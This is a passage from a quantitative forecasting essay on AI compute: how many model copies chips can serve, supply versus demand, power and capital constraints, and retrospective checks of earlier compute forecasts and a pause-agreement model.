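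Half is a reasonable central value for s, though nobody has measured it. In Gundlach and colleagues' study, the two gains that grow with scale make up about 72% of the 22,000-fold total, measured logarithmically, but Barnett's results and recent progress from better data suggest a lower share. A forecaster should raise s if developers with flat compute start to fall behind, and lower it if models keep improving at the old pace while training and experimental compute barely grow.

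If compute growth slows but doesn't stop, the forecaster can give the date for s = 1/2 and show the dates for the other two values of s as a range. On the seven-month trend, the 50% time horizon reaches a work-month around April 2028. If compute growth falls to 2x a year and algorithms have been improving 3x a year, the central date is July 2029, with a range from January 2029 to April 2030. If compute stops growing, the forecast depends more on s than on anything else, so a single date would be misleading.

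The software-only scenario then needs its own date and probability. If s is one half and compute grows 2x a year, algorithms improve about 2.3x a year, but they would have to improve 6x a year to make up for the missing hardware. To close that gap, AI would have to slightly more than double the speed of algorithmic progress. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of automated researchers would fall just short. With an elasticity of 2.58, ten times as many researchers would be more than enough if progress rises nearly in proportion to research effort.

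## Forecasting use when compute is short

The dates so far mark when a capability first exists, for example when a developer has a model that can do a month of programming work. A forecast about jobs or prices usually needs a later date, when enough copies of that model can run to make a difference. The number of copies is:

copies = tokens the available chips can produce per second / tokens each copy produces per second

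Large models and long inputs reduce how many tokens chips can produce, so a system can exist for a year or more before many people can use it.

The number of copies needed depends on the work. Twice as many customer service agents can answer about twice as many customers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam looks at experiments in which many agents worked in parallel. Adding agents often got work done sooner, but the benefit on harder problems shrank very quickly. He warns that there are few such experiments. If these results hold, a forecast of scientific breakthroughs depends mainly on when the first capable model exists, while a forecast of how much routine work AI does depends more on the number of copies.

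### How many users the chips could serve

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The chips process all the input tokens of a request at once, so they use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory, and their speed is limited by how fast they can do arithmetic. They write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they fetch the model's parameters again (about 500 gigabytes) along with stored data about the conversation so far. Their writing speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves out of memory.

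Users served together can share each fetch of the parameters. Suppose a rack of 72 GB200 chips serves B users, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Under ideal conditions, the rack needs:

arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The chips can read one request while they write the answer to another, so whichever takes longer, memory access or arithmetic, limits the rack's speed. Below about 870 users, memory access takes longer, and each extra user raises the rack's total output. Above that, arithmetic takes longer, and the rack can write at most 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

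Real racks are slower than this calculation implies. Epoch AI fitted a more detailed version to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has nearly the same design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Epoch then scaled the estimate up to the 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 faster GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

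The last column of the table shows the results divided by 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as roughly the slowest speed users will accept.

| Input length | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Simultaneous users |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 14 million |

A simultaneous user is someone receiving text at that moment. Most people spend far more time reading and thinking than receiving text. If each person received text for ten minutes a day, spread evenly around the clock, even the lowest figure, 14 million simultaneous users, would be enough for 2 billion people. The same chips could run only 14 million agents, because an agent can produce text all day.

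The estimate leaves out the other 60% or so of the world's AI compute, and including it could multiply the estimate by up to 2.5. The estimate also assumes that every Blackwell chip sold is running and serving users, although developers use about half their compute for research. These two simplifications roughly cancel out. The size of the model matters more. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as the price of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi sells close to cost, so GPT-5.5 probably costs almost four times as much to run. At that cost, the chips could serve about 4 million to 150 million simultaneous users. People also tend to use AI at the same hours, so a provider can run short of chips in the afternoon and have idle ones at night.

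### Comparing capacity with demand

Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion a second for all providers. These counts very likely include input tokens. If users send eight tokens for every one they receive, fewer than 600 million of the 5 billion are output, or about 3% of the 20 billion the Blackwell chips could generate. Epoch AI concludes only that there was enough capacity for short and medium-length requests, apparently because it compared all 5 billion tokens with output capacity.

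Potential demand is much higher. Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens per working day, if their inputs averaged 25,000 tokens. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI daily. If they all used it as heavily as these companies' staff, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could supply 6 billion a second with 25,000-token inputs, so programmers alone could use up to two thirds of the supply. However, demand would reach the upper figure only if every engineer used as many tokens as Apple's full $300 limit would buy.

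Demand also seems to be growing faster than capacity. The number of tokens served grows about 10x a year, while Epoch AI's estimate of capacity for a fixed model grows 3.4x. Use as a share of capacity would then grow by a factor of 10 / 3.4 = 2.9 each year. Starting from about 3%, it would reach 100% after:

ln(20 / 0.56) / ln(2.9) = 3.3 years

Each halving of usable capacity makes that date about eight months earlier, so GPT-5.5's larger size alone would make it more than a year earlier. Longer inputs would make it earlier still.

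The 10x figure probably overstates growth in demand for a fixed model. If providers served ten times as many tokens with 3.4 times the capacity, they must have used their chips more fully or switched to models that need less compute per token. The remaining factor of 2.9 is close to the earlier estimate from open models' prices that the cost of running a given capability falls about 3x each year. Lower prices also encourage people to use more tokens. Token counts also give text already in a chip's memory the same weight as new text, although providers charge much less to reuse it.

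### Why agent capacity grew faster than compute

Agents put different demands on chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6x, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit compute. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x for agent capacity. Each agent request adds about 1,000 new tokens to 262,000 that the chips have already read and stored.

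Stored text takes up a lot of memory. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, an 8,000-token conversation takes about 280 megabytes, so a 262,000-token one takes about 9 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. Once the model is loaded, the rack has room for about 1,400 of the longer conversations or 46,000 of the shorter ones. SemiAnalysis notes that providers have to move some of this data to slower memory or disks, which is hard to do efficiently.

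Newer chips improved most at this kind of work. One GB300 has about eight times the agent capacity of an H200, a chip from Nvidia's previous generation. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak compute but 73% of its agent capacity.

That jump is unlikely to happen again soon. Epoch AI expects only a 2.2x gain from the GB300 to the next generation, Vera Rubin. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and growth in total capacity tends to fall toward growth in the capacity added by sales. About 3.3x a year is therefore a better growth rate for forecasting than 4.6x.

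The index could also overstate past growth. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300 chips delivered only about half the predicted output. An error that affects all chips equally would leave the growth rate unchanged. But if Blackwell chips deliver half the predicted output and older chips deliver all of it, agent capacity may have grown only about 3x.

### From the first copy to ten million

Suppose a developer finishes a model in mid-2028 that can do a month of programming work. The model takes ten times as much computing to run as Kimi K2.6 and works with 128,000-token inputs. At the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell chips could have run about 1.4 million copies. If capacity grows 3.3x a year, Blackwell chips and their successors could run 28 million by mid-2028. A developer that has 15% of that capacity and uses half of its share for customers could run about 2.1 million copies for them.

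Now suppose that the forecast concerns the job market for programmers, and that 10 million copies would be enough to affect it. That is one copy for every three software engineers in the world. The developer would need 4.7 times as much capacity, which takes:

ln(4.7) / ln(3.3) = 1.3 years

The model exists in mid-2028, but 10 million copies can't run until autumn 2029. If better software also cuts the compute needed to run the model by a factor of three each year, the wait shrinks to about eight months. Including chips other than Blackwell would move the autumn 2029 date up by nine months at most, and probably by less, because Blackwell chips account for a larger share of agent capacity than of compute.

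A copy of an AI model can work 168 hours a week, so ten million copies working nonstop at human speed would put in as many hours as 42 million people working 40 hours a week. A forecaster who counts one copy as one worker underestimates the work done, unless the copies spend most of their time waiting for people.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, get higher numbers from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory through 2027. They estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound for cheap models at nearly 2 billion agents. These estimates describe what the chips could do once they are running, and Li and Bye note that data center construction could delay that.

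### How a shortage appears

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. According to Scientific American, Anthropic had made sessions use up those limits faster at busy times. It also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, and it had already lowered the model's default level of reasoning. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to 4 million.

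Usage limits are weak evidence of a general shortage. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy and computing, points out in the same article that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee therefore has a reason to limit heavy users even when it has idle chips. A company might also close a video service because the service earns too little.

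Rental prices are better evidence. The hourly price of renting chips rose 30% in 2026 even though newer chips normally make compute cheaper, so buyers wanted more than the market could supply at the old price.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows how much one buyer would pay. If the rent of $15 billion a year paid for that site alone, the price would be:

$15 billion / (280,000 × 8,760 hours) = $6.10 per H100-equivalent per hour

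OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill works out to about $2 an hour, using the average of its compute at the start and end of the year. Anthropic actually pays less than $6.10 an hour because its rent also covers part of Colossus 2. If that part is as large as Colossus 1, the price is about $3. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

The deal also means that SpaceXAI expected to gain more from renting out its first large site than from using it. So one developer can be short of compute while another has capacity to spare. A forecaster who sees Anthropic tighten its limits should check whether other companies are doing the same before concluding that compute is short everywhere.

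### Who gets the largest models

When demand for a large model exceeds capacity, a provider can raise the price, limit use or send some requests to a smaller model. Heim thinks AI companies currently prefer limits to higher prices, because limits let everyone keep some access, but he expects prices to rise eventually. ChatGPT's automatic mode already selects a model for each question, so a simple question needn't use the most expensive one. Anthropic has made Claude Sonnet, a smaller model, a default. The number of users and the subscription price don't reflect this kind of rationing.

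Ordinary users lose little from a compute shortage because their questions need few tokens and smaller models keep improving. Someone who receives twenty 1,000-token answers a day uses 600,000 output tokens a month. At list prices, those tokens cost $2.40 from Kimi K2.6 and $18 from GPT-5.5, not counting input. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as GPT-5 had in August 2025, so a user who switched to Kimi K2.6 would be less than a year behind the best models.

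A programmer has more reason to pay for a large model. At Meta's rate of a million output tokens a day, a programmer would spend about $60 a day on Claude Opus 4.7 or $12 on Kimi K2.6, including typical input. Over 250 working days, the larger model would cost $12,000 more. A company may pay that if the model improves a well-paid engineer's work by a few percent, but few people would pay it for casual use. As prices rise, use of the largest models therefore shifts toward programmers and others whose work justifies the cost.

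Cheaper tokens don't always lower the cost of a task. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The price of a given model fell by about 10% a year, while the price of a given level of quality fell by about 52%. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

A forecast of token use should therefore allow for growth in both tokens per task and the number of users. Zhu's estimate of the quality-adjusted fall also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Excluding benchmarks that models may have seen in training changes the yearly rate by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a main estimate of 0.73.

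### Serving users or training the next model

A developer has to divide its chips between users and research. Heim cites reports that about 60% went to research and development, a little more than OpenAI's even split in 2025.

Taking chips from users reduces revenue. Suppose a developer rents 4 gigawatts of compute at $13 billion per gigawatt per year, roughly what OpenAI paid in 2025. Half of this capacity serves users and earns $30 billion per gigawatt, so the developer takes in $60 billion and pays $52 billion for compute. If it moves one gigawatt from users to research, research compute rises by half, but revenue falls to $30 billion. Investors then have to cover a $22 billion gap before they pay for any expansion.

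Anthropic's growth shows how revenue from users can pay for more compute. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The new rate equals $7.5 billion a quarter, more than its reported compute bill of about $6 billion for the second quarter. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI. The chips it adds can later train models as well as serve users. Serving more users today may therefore delay a developer's next model but leave it with more compute for the one after that.

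Developers' own staff are also becoming heavy users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

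Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending has recently doubled roughly every month. It can't keep growing that fast for long, because at 62% a month, the median researcher's use would reach almost $800,000 a day after a year. Long before then, OpenAI would have to take chips from customers or experiments, or find much cheaper ways to run its agents.

Compute used by internal agents can count as both inference and research, because the agents run finished models to help build new ones. A forecaster can avoid counting chips twice by dividing a developer's compute among customers, internal agents, experiments and training runs, and checking that the shares add up to 100%. If a forecast assigns 60% to research and 60% to customers, at least one of those shares has to fall.

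### When firms are the limit

Even with plenty of chips, companies may adopt AI slowly. A firm has to give agents access to its data, check that this is secure, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Someone also has to review the work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. In a more detailed breakdown, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If half the results are wrong or incomplete, a person who can review ten results a day can't make good use of a hundred agents.

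This explanation fits the estimate that measured use would take only about 3% of the Blackwell chips' capacity. It also fits the slow spread of diagnostic AI in healthcare, where more chips would have done little to speed up hospitals' approval and training.

People can adopt AI much faster when they don't have to wait for an organization to change. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, though part of the rise could come from authors becoming more willing to disclose it. Stewart reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Demand outside large companies can therefore grow even if those companies adopt AI slowly.

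Surveys of companies can't settle the question alone. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and the consulting firm McKinsey asks companies how widely they use it and whether it affects their earnings. A firm with one chatbot subscription and a firm with thousands of agents can both answer that they use AI. The share of firms using AI could therefore grow slowly while their demand for compute grows tenfold. Flat earnings could mean that firms haven't reorganized their work, or that they can't afford enough of the best models. A forecaster should compare these surveys with data on prices and use:

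| What to measure | If compute is the limit | If firms are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the largest models, at fixed quality | Rises or stops falling | Keeps falling |
| Working chips at busy hours | Almost all in use | Many idle |
| Use after a provider raises its limits | Jumps within weeks | Barely changes |
| Use of small, cheap models | Grows quickly as buyers switch | Grows about as slowly as use of large ones |
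| Companies' paid allowances | Used up early | Partly unused |

Raising usage limits is the most useful test because it changes a firm's supply of compute while its staff and rules stay the same. Providers have data from these increases but seldom publish it. Rental prices are public, but they can rise because developers want more chips for training, even if demand from ordinary firms is flat.

The evidence so far suggests that compute limits programmers and other heavy users of the largest models, while most other firms are limited mainly by how quickly they can change the way they work. A forecast should use the later of two dates for each group: when there are enough chips to run the copies of the models it needs, and when its firms are ready to use them.

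In the earlier example, the model is finished in mid-2028, and the chips could run 10 million copies by autumn 2029. If firms need three years from mid-2028 to reorganize their work, they won't be using all the copies until mid-2031, even if data centers are built faster. If firms need only one year, they will be ready in mid-2029 and will have to wait a few months for chips.

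## Putting the steps together and checking earlier forecasts

A forecast to the end of 2029 shows how the steps fit together. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's September figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had 2.93 million of these between them, or 18%. Using a May estimate of about 2.7 million instead would move the dates below by less than four months.

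### Three cases for world compute

In the first case, world compute keeps tripling each year, as it did in 2025. This is already slightly high if chip sales grow only 2.5x a year. In the second case, world compute grows 2.5x a year. In the third, it grows 2.5x a year through 2027 and 2x a year after that.

A supply-chain forecast gives the third case some support. Dean (2025), whose *Compute Forecast* supplied the hardware projections for the *AI 2027* scenario, expected memory and packaging to limit chip production until 2027. After that, he expected a shortage of space in the most advanced chip factories to cut growth in production from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x. If chips also get 1.35x more efficient each year, the amount of compute added each year would grow only 1.7x annually. Starting from his 2027 totals, the world's stock would then double in 2028 and grow 1.85x in 2029, to about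 370 million H100-equivalents, close to the 400 million in the third case.

In all three cases, OpenAI and Anthropic grow 4x a year until they hold 80% of the world total. After that, they grow only as fast as that total.

| | World grows 3x | World grows 2.5x | 2.5x, then 2x from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2027 | 144 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| World compute, end of 2029 | 1,296 million | 625 million | 400 million |
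| The two developers, end of 2029 | 750 million | 500 million | 320 million |
| Their share, end of 2029 | 58% | 80% | 80% |
| When their growth slows | early 2031 | February 2029 | October 2028 |

World compute differs by a factor of 3.2 between the first and last cases, but the developers' compute differs by a factor of only 2.3, because the developers take a larger share when world compute grows slowly.

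Compute growth of 4x a year is a fair assumption for 2026 but may be too high for 2027. If compute per watt improves 1.4x a year, OpenAI would need about 5.4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 15.5 a year later to grow that fast. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each of the two companies at the end of 2026, but OpenAI's plan for 2027 is only "low double-digit" gigawatts.

Retired chips hardly affect these totals. Epoch AI's sales data doesn't subtract them, but all the chips running at the end of 2025 would make up only 4% of the total four years later, even in the slowest case.

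### Average power and peak power

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents used 1.9 gigawatts, which is about 0.9 million per gigawatt. If that ratio improves 1.4x a year, a gigawatt will support 0.9 × 1.4^4 = 3.5 million at the end of 2029. Dividing each world total by 3.5 million gives the power rating of the computing equipment in gigawatts. Cooling and other losses add about a fifth to that.

| | World grows 3x | World grows 2.5x | 2.5x, then 2x from 2028 |
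|---|---|---|---|
| Rated IT power | 375 GW | 180 GW | 115 GW |
| Rated power of whole sites | 450 GW | 220 GW | 140 GW |
| Average use at 60% of rating | 270 GW | 130 GW | 84 GW |

The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that the world's data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 108 gigawatts, but the first two rows of the table show peak power. Builders have to provide for the peak, which a site seldom reaches. The Virginia utility Dominion told Epoch AI that data centers there use 60% of their capacity on average, and other experts put the figure at 40–50%. The IEA's average therefore implies 180 to 270 gigawatts of rated capacity.

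The last row of the table, which allows a fair comparison, shows the slowest case fitting under the IEA's total, but that total also includes ordinary data centers. In its 2024 study, Epoch expected those in the US to need about 60 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, or 30 gigawatts on average if they use half of it. That leaves at most 78 gigawatts for AI, slightly less than even the slowest case needs. AI sites may also run closer to their limits than other data centers. If they ran at 80% of their rated capacity, the slowest case would use 112 gigawatts, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use.

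The 3x case needs 3.5 times as much power as is left for AI. To fit within that power, compute per watt would have to improve 1.9x a year instead of 1.4x. Even 1.4x may be optimistic, since OpenAI's compute per gigawatt rose about 1.25x in 2024 and 1.4x in 2025. At 1.3x a year, every power figure in the table would be a third higher. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by a research institute for the electricity industry, assumes gains of 33–52% a year. Part of that gain comes from doing arithmetic with fewer digits, which doesn't increase compute per watt when compute is counted in 8-bit operations.

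The IEA's number is a projection, and builders could exceed it. But anyone who extends the 3x trend to 2029 is predicting that the world will build several times more power for AI than energy analysts expect. The three cases add about 200, 80 and 35 gigawatts of IT power in 2029 alone. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt for chips and buildings, these additions would cost $10 trillion, $4 trillion and $1.7 trillion. If the largest technology companies' capital spending keeps growing 1.7x a year from $700 billion in 2026, it will reach $3.4 trillion in 2029, which would roughly pay for the middle case but only a third of the 3x case.

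The middle case is also closer than the 3x case to the earlier estimate of US power supply, which was 30 gigawatts for new chips in 2028. If the US has 70% of the world's new capacity, that corresponds to 43 gigawatts worldwide. The middle case adds 45 gigawatts that year, while the 3x case adds 93.

### When a model could do a year of work

In the earlier examples, a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 grows to a work-month by spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months, and by spring 2027 if it doubles every four. The two developers' compute is still growing 4x a year on both dates in all three cases, so which case is right doesn't affect when the horizon reaches a work-month.

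Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, so the cases have time to diverge. The table assumes that research keeps a constant share of the developers' compute. Under the proportional rule, capability growth slows by the same proportion as compute growth. The alternative treats half of algorithmic progress as independent of compute and assumes that algorithms have been improving 3x a year.

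| World compute | Seven-month trend, proportional | Seven-month trend, algorithms half independent | Four-month trend, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3x | May 2030 | May 2030 | August 2028 |
| Grows 2.5x | December 2030 | October 2030 | August 2028 |
| 2.5x, then 2x | December 2031 | May 2031 | August 2028 |

For example, in the middle case the developers' growth slows in February 2029. By then the horizon has doubled 4.9 times on the seven-month trend and has 2.1 doublings left. Each of these takes 10.6 months instead of seven, so together they take 22 months.

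The forecast date depends most on the starting trend. Switching from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time brings the middle case forward by 28 months. The world growth rate makes a difference of 19 months between the fastest and slowest cases, but only on the slower trend. Treating algorithms as half independent brings the date forward by two months in the middle case and seven in the slowest.

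The forecast dates also depend on the limit on the developers' share. With a limit of 50%, growth in the middle case slows in early 2028, and the date for the work-year moves to mid-2031. In the slowest case, it moves to summer 2032. On the four-month trend, the date slips only to early 2029, even in the slowest case.

A forecaster with a week to work should therefore spend most of it studying how fast horizons are growing and why, rather than refining the count of chips. Hardware matters more for harder milestones. Requiring 80% success widens the gap between the fastest and slowest cases on the seven-month trend from 19 months to about two and a half years.

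These dates are better for comparing assumptions than for planning. They come from extending the horizon trend beyond one work-month, which the METR researcher quoted earlier advised against, and they don't account for software-only acceleration.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Dean published his projections in April 2025, so the end of that year is a short but useful test.

| | Dean's forecast for 2025 | Later estimate |
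|---|---|---|
| Compute added by new chips during the year | 11 million H100-equivalents | about 13 million |
| Total compute sold by the end of the year | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Leading developer's average compute | 1 million | about 1.1 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's compute bill | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Compute per gigawatt | 1.2 million | about 0.9 million |

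He gave two figures for the compute bill in different parts of the forecast, and the higher one was almost exactly right. The largest error was in compute per gigawatt. His total of 15 gigawatts was too low for the number of chips he expected, but not far from the 18 gigawatts that the 16 million running H100-equivalents would need.

Dean expected 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. The first figure now looks low, because the total sold will reach about 53 million if sales grow 2.5x this year. He also expected a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP to finish by February 2026. According to EPRI, xAI's Grok 3 used about a tenth of that a year earlier. Nobody outside the companies can check this forecast, because developers have disclosed little about more recent runs.

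Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 500 times as much compute as Grok 3 used. If the compute used in the largest run grows 4x a year from February 2025, it would reach that level in August 2029. A nine-month run on H100s at 40% of their 16-bit speed would take about 21 million chips. That is only 7% of what the two developers have at the end of 2029 in the slowest case, so the conclusion looks safer now than in 2024. The study left open whether anyone will choose to do such a run.

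The study's conclusion was right, but its power estimate was too low. It assumed that AI data centers in the US would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, or 47% a year. That implies 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 13 if the US has three quarters of the world's AI compute. EPRI's 2025 estimate of 5 gigawatts, rising to more than 50 by 2030, also seems to have started too low.

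In a third forecast, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extended the growth of 2019–2025 to June 2030, when the largest single system would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* (2025) reported that, according to the paper, companies could probably find the chips and money, but no existing industrial site uses that much power.

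Power is on schedule so far. Colossus 1, the leading system in early 2025, had about 300 megawatts. Steady growth from there to 9 gigawatts would reach 0.9 gigawatts in November 2026 and 2.3 gigawatts in spring 2028. Amazon's New Carlisle site had just over 1 gigawatt in November, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site is due to reach 2.26 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Compute is ahead of schedule. At the paper's growth rate of 2.5x a year, Colossus 1's 200,000 H100-equivalents would have grown to 1 million by now, and Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million. The price looks too low, because the chips for a 9-gigawatt system would cost $315 billion at the roughly $35 billion per gigawatt that Anthropic's chips recently cost.

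Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted faster growth, with the largest training cluster growing tenfold every two years. It would go from about 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 gigawatt in 2026 to 10 million and 10 gigawatts in 2028, then 100 million and 100 gigawatts in 2030. The 2026 figures were very accurate. The 2028 compute figure could also prove close, since tenfold growth in two years is about 3.2x a year and the largest site's compute has been growing 3.3x a year. But he predicted that power would grow as fast as compute, and it has grown only 2.3x a year. His 10 gigawatts for 2028 is more than four times the power of the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that year.

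Forecasts of the number of chips have therefore held up well over one or two years, while converting those numbers into power and money has been less reliable. But all these tests come from a period of rapid growth, when extending a trend line would have worked about as well as studying factories and power plants, so we can't yet tell from them which method would predict a slowdown.

### Auditing a six-month doubling time

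Models about other subjects often take a growth rate for compute as an input. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreement between two rival countries to pause AI development. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumes development, the faster it can progress and the less time its rival has to find out and respond. Eventually, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

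Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months (4x a year), and labels this an assumption rather than an estimate. That rate matches OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI's share of the world's compute was rising then. A country has much less room to increase its share, so its compute should grow at closer to the world's rate of 2.5x to 3x a year.

The assumption is demanding. If the pause starts at the end of 2029 with the middle case's 625 million H100-equivalents, two years of growth at 4x a year would bring the total to 10 billion. Even if compute per watt keeps improving 1.4x a year, running them would take about 1,500 gigawatts, more than the combined capacity of all US power plants, which is roughly 1,200 gigawatts.

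For two equally advanced countries, Gan gives a formula for the last month in which cooperation can hold:

d = (1/γ) × ln[(e^(γΔ) − 1) / (e^(γw) − 1)]

Here Δ is the lead, in months of full-speed progress, that would make cheating decisive, and w is the shortest response time at which the agreement still works. The example uses 12 months for Δ and 6.89 for w. The monthly growth rate of research capacity, γ, is half the logarithmic growth rate of compute. Only γ changes in the table below.

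| Growth of installed compute | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| 4x a year | month 12.4 |
| 3x a year | month 14.8 |
| 2.5x a year | month 17.2 |
| 2x a year | month 21.9 |

Such an agreement lasts longer when hardware grows more slowly, so the six-month assumption makes Gan's result pessimistic. Gan acknowledges that a pause could also discourage investors from paying for new chips. The basic argument still holds, because the time to respond shrinks as long as compute grows at all. But Gan's estimates in months depend on the growth rate, so readers should check that rate before using them.

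### Chips that developers choose not to use

Installed compute limits training, but developers sometimes choose to use less than they have. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run was on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and, according to the Associated Press, said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

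A short pause can delay a training run by less than the length of the pause, because new chips keep arriving. Suppose a developer postpones a six-month training run by two months while its compute grows 4x a year. The run then starts with 26% more compute. If it can use all of that compute, training takes 4.8 months and finishes about three weeks late. If it can't use the new chips, it finishes two months late.

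Regular pauses delay progress by a fixed amount but don't slow its growth rate. If a developer stops training for a quarter of every year, its average training compute is 25% lower, and if compute grows 4x a year, it reaches each level two and a half months later. Growth slows only if pauses take up a larger share of each year than of the year before. The August pauses were therefore too short to affect a forecast for 2029, but an open-ended pause needs its own scenario, with a probability and a length. The chips may not sit idle during a pause, since a developer can use many of them to serve customers with older models.

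### What to watch, and when

The second and third cases are identical until the end of 2027, so counting running chips cannot distinguish them before 2028. The table gives values that would favor each case. The thresholds for the largest site and for capital spending are judgments, and the rest follow from the arithmetic above.

| When the data arrives | Measure | World grows 3x | World grows 2.5x | Slows to 2x in 2028 |
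|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Compute sold in 2026 | 39 million H100-equivalents | 32 million | 32 million |
| January 2028 | Compute at the largest site | over 5 million | about 4 million | under 2.5 million |
| Early 2028 | Compute running at the end of 2027 | 144 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Early 2028 | Planned capital spending for 2028, compared with 2027 | more than 2x | 1.6x to 1.9x | under 1.4x |
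| Early 2029 | Compute sold in 2028, compared with 2027 | 3x | 2.5x | about 1.7x |
| Early 2029 | IT power added for AI in 2028 | 93 GW | 45 GW | 24 GW |

In the slowest case, builders add about as much power in 2028 as the 25 gigawatts they added in 2027. A year without growth in added power would therefore be a clear sign of a slowdown, even though total compute would still double.

Capital spending is the earliest indicator, because companies announce it before they install anything. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to pass their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If, after that, they still plan to increase spending 1.7x a year in 2027 and 2028, the middle case becomes more likely.

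A full year of sales from all chipmakers is a much better test than one strong quarter from one company. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is still only about 25% of the 8 million that the whole industry has to average per quarter to reach 32 million for the year.

Two other measurements test the parts of the forecast that don't depend on world supply. The first is OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2026. About 5.4 gigawatts would mean its compute is still growing 4x a year, while 4 gigawatts would mean growth of about 2.9x, no faster than the world's compute grew in 2025. The second is the 50% time horizon in April 2027, which should be about 130 hours if it doubles every four months and about 50 hours if it doubles every seven. METR would need longer tasks to tell these two rates apart. Since the doubling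 time affects the dates more than anything else in the forecast, that result would be more useful than another year of chip sales data.
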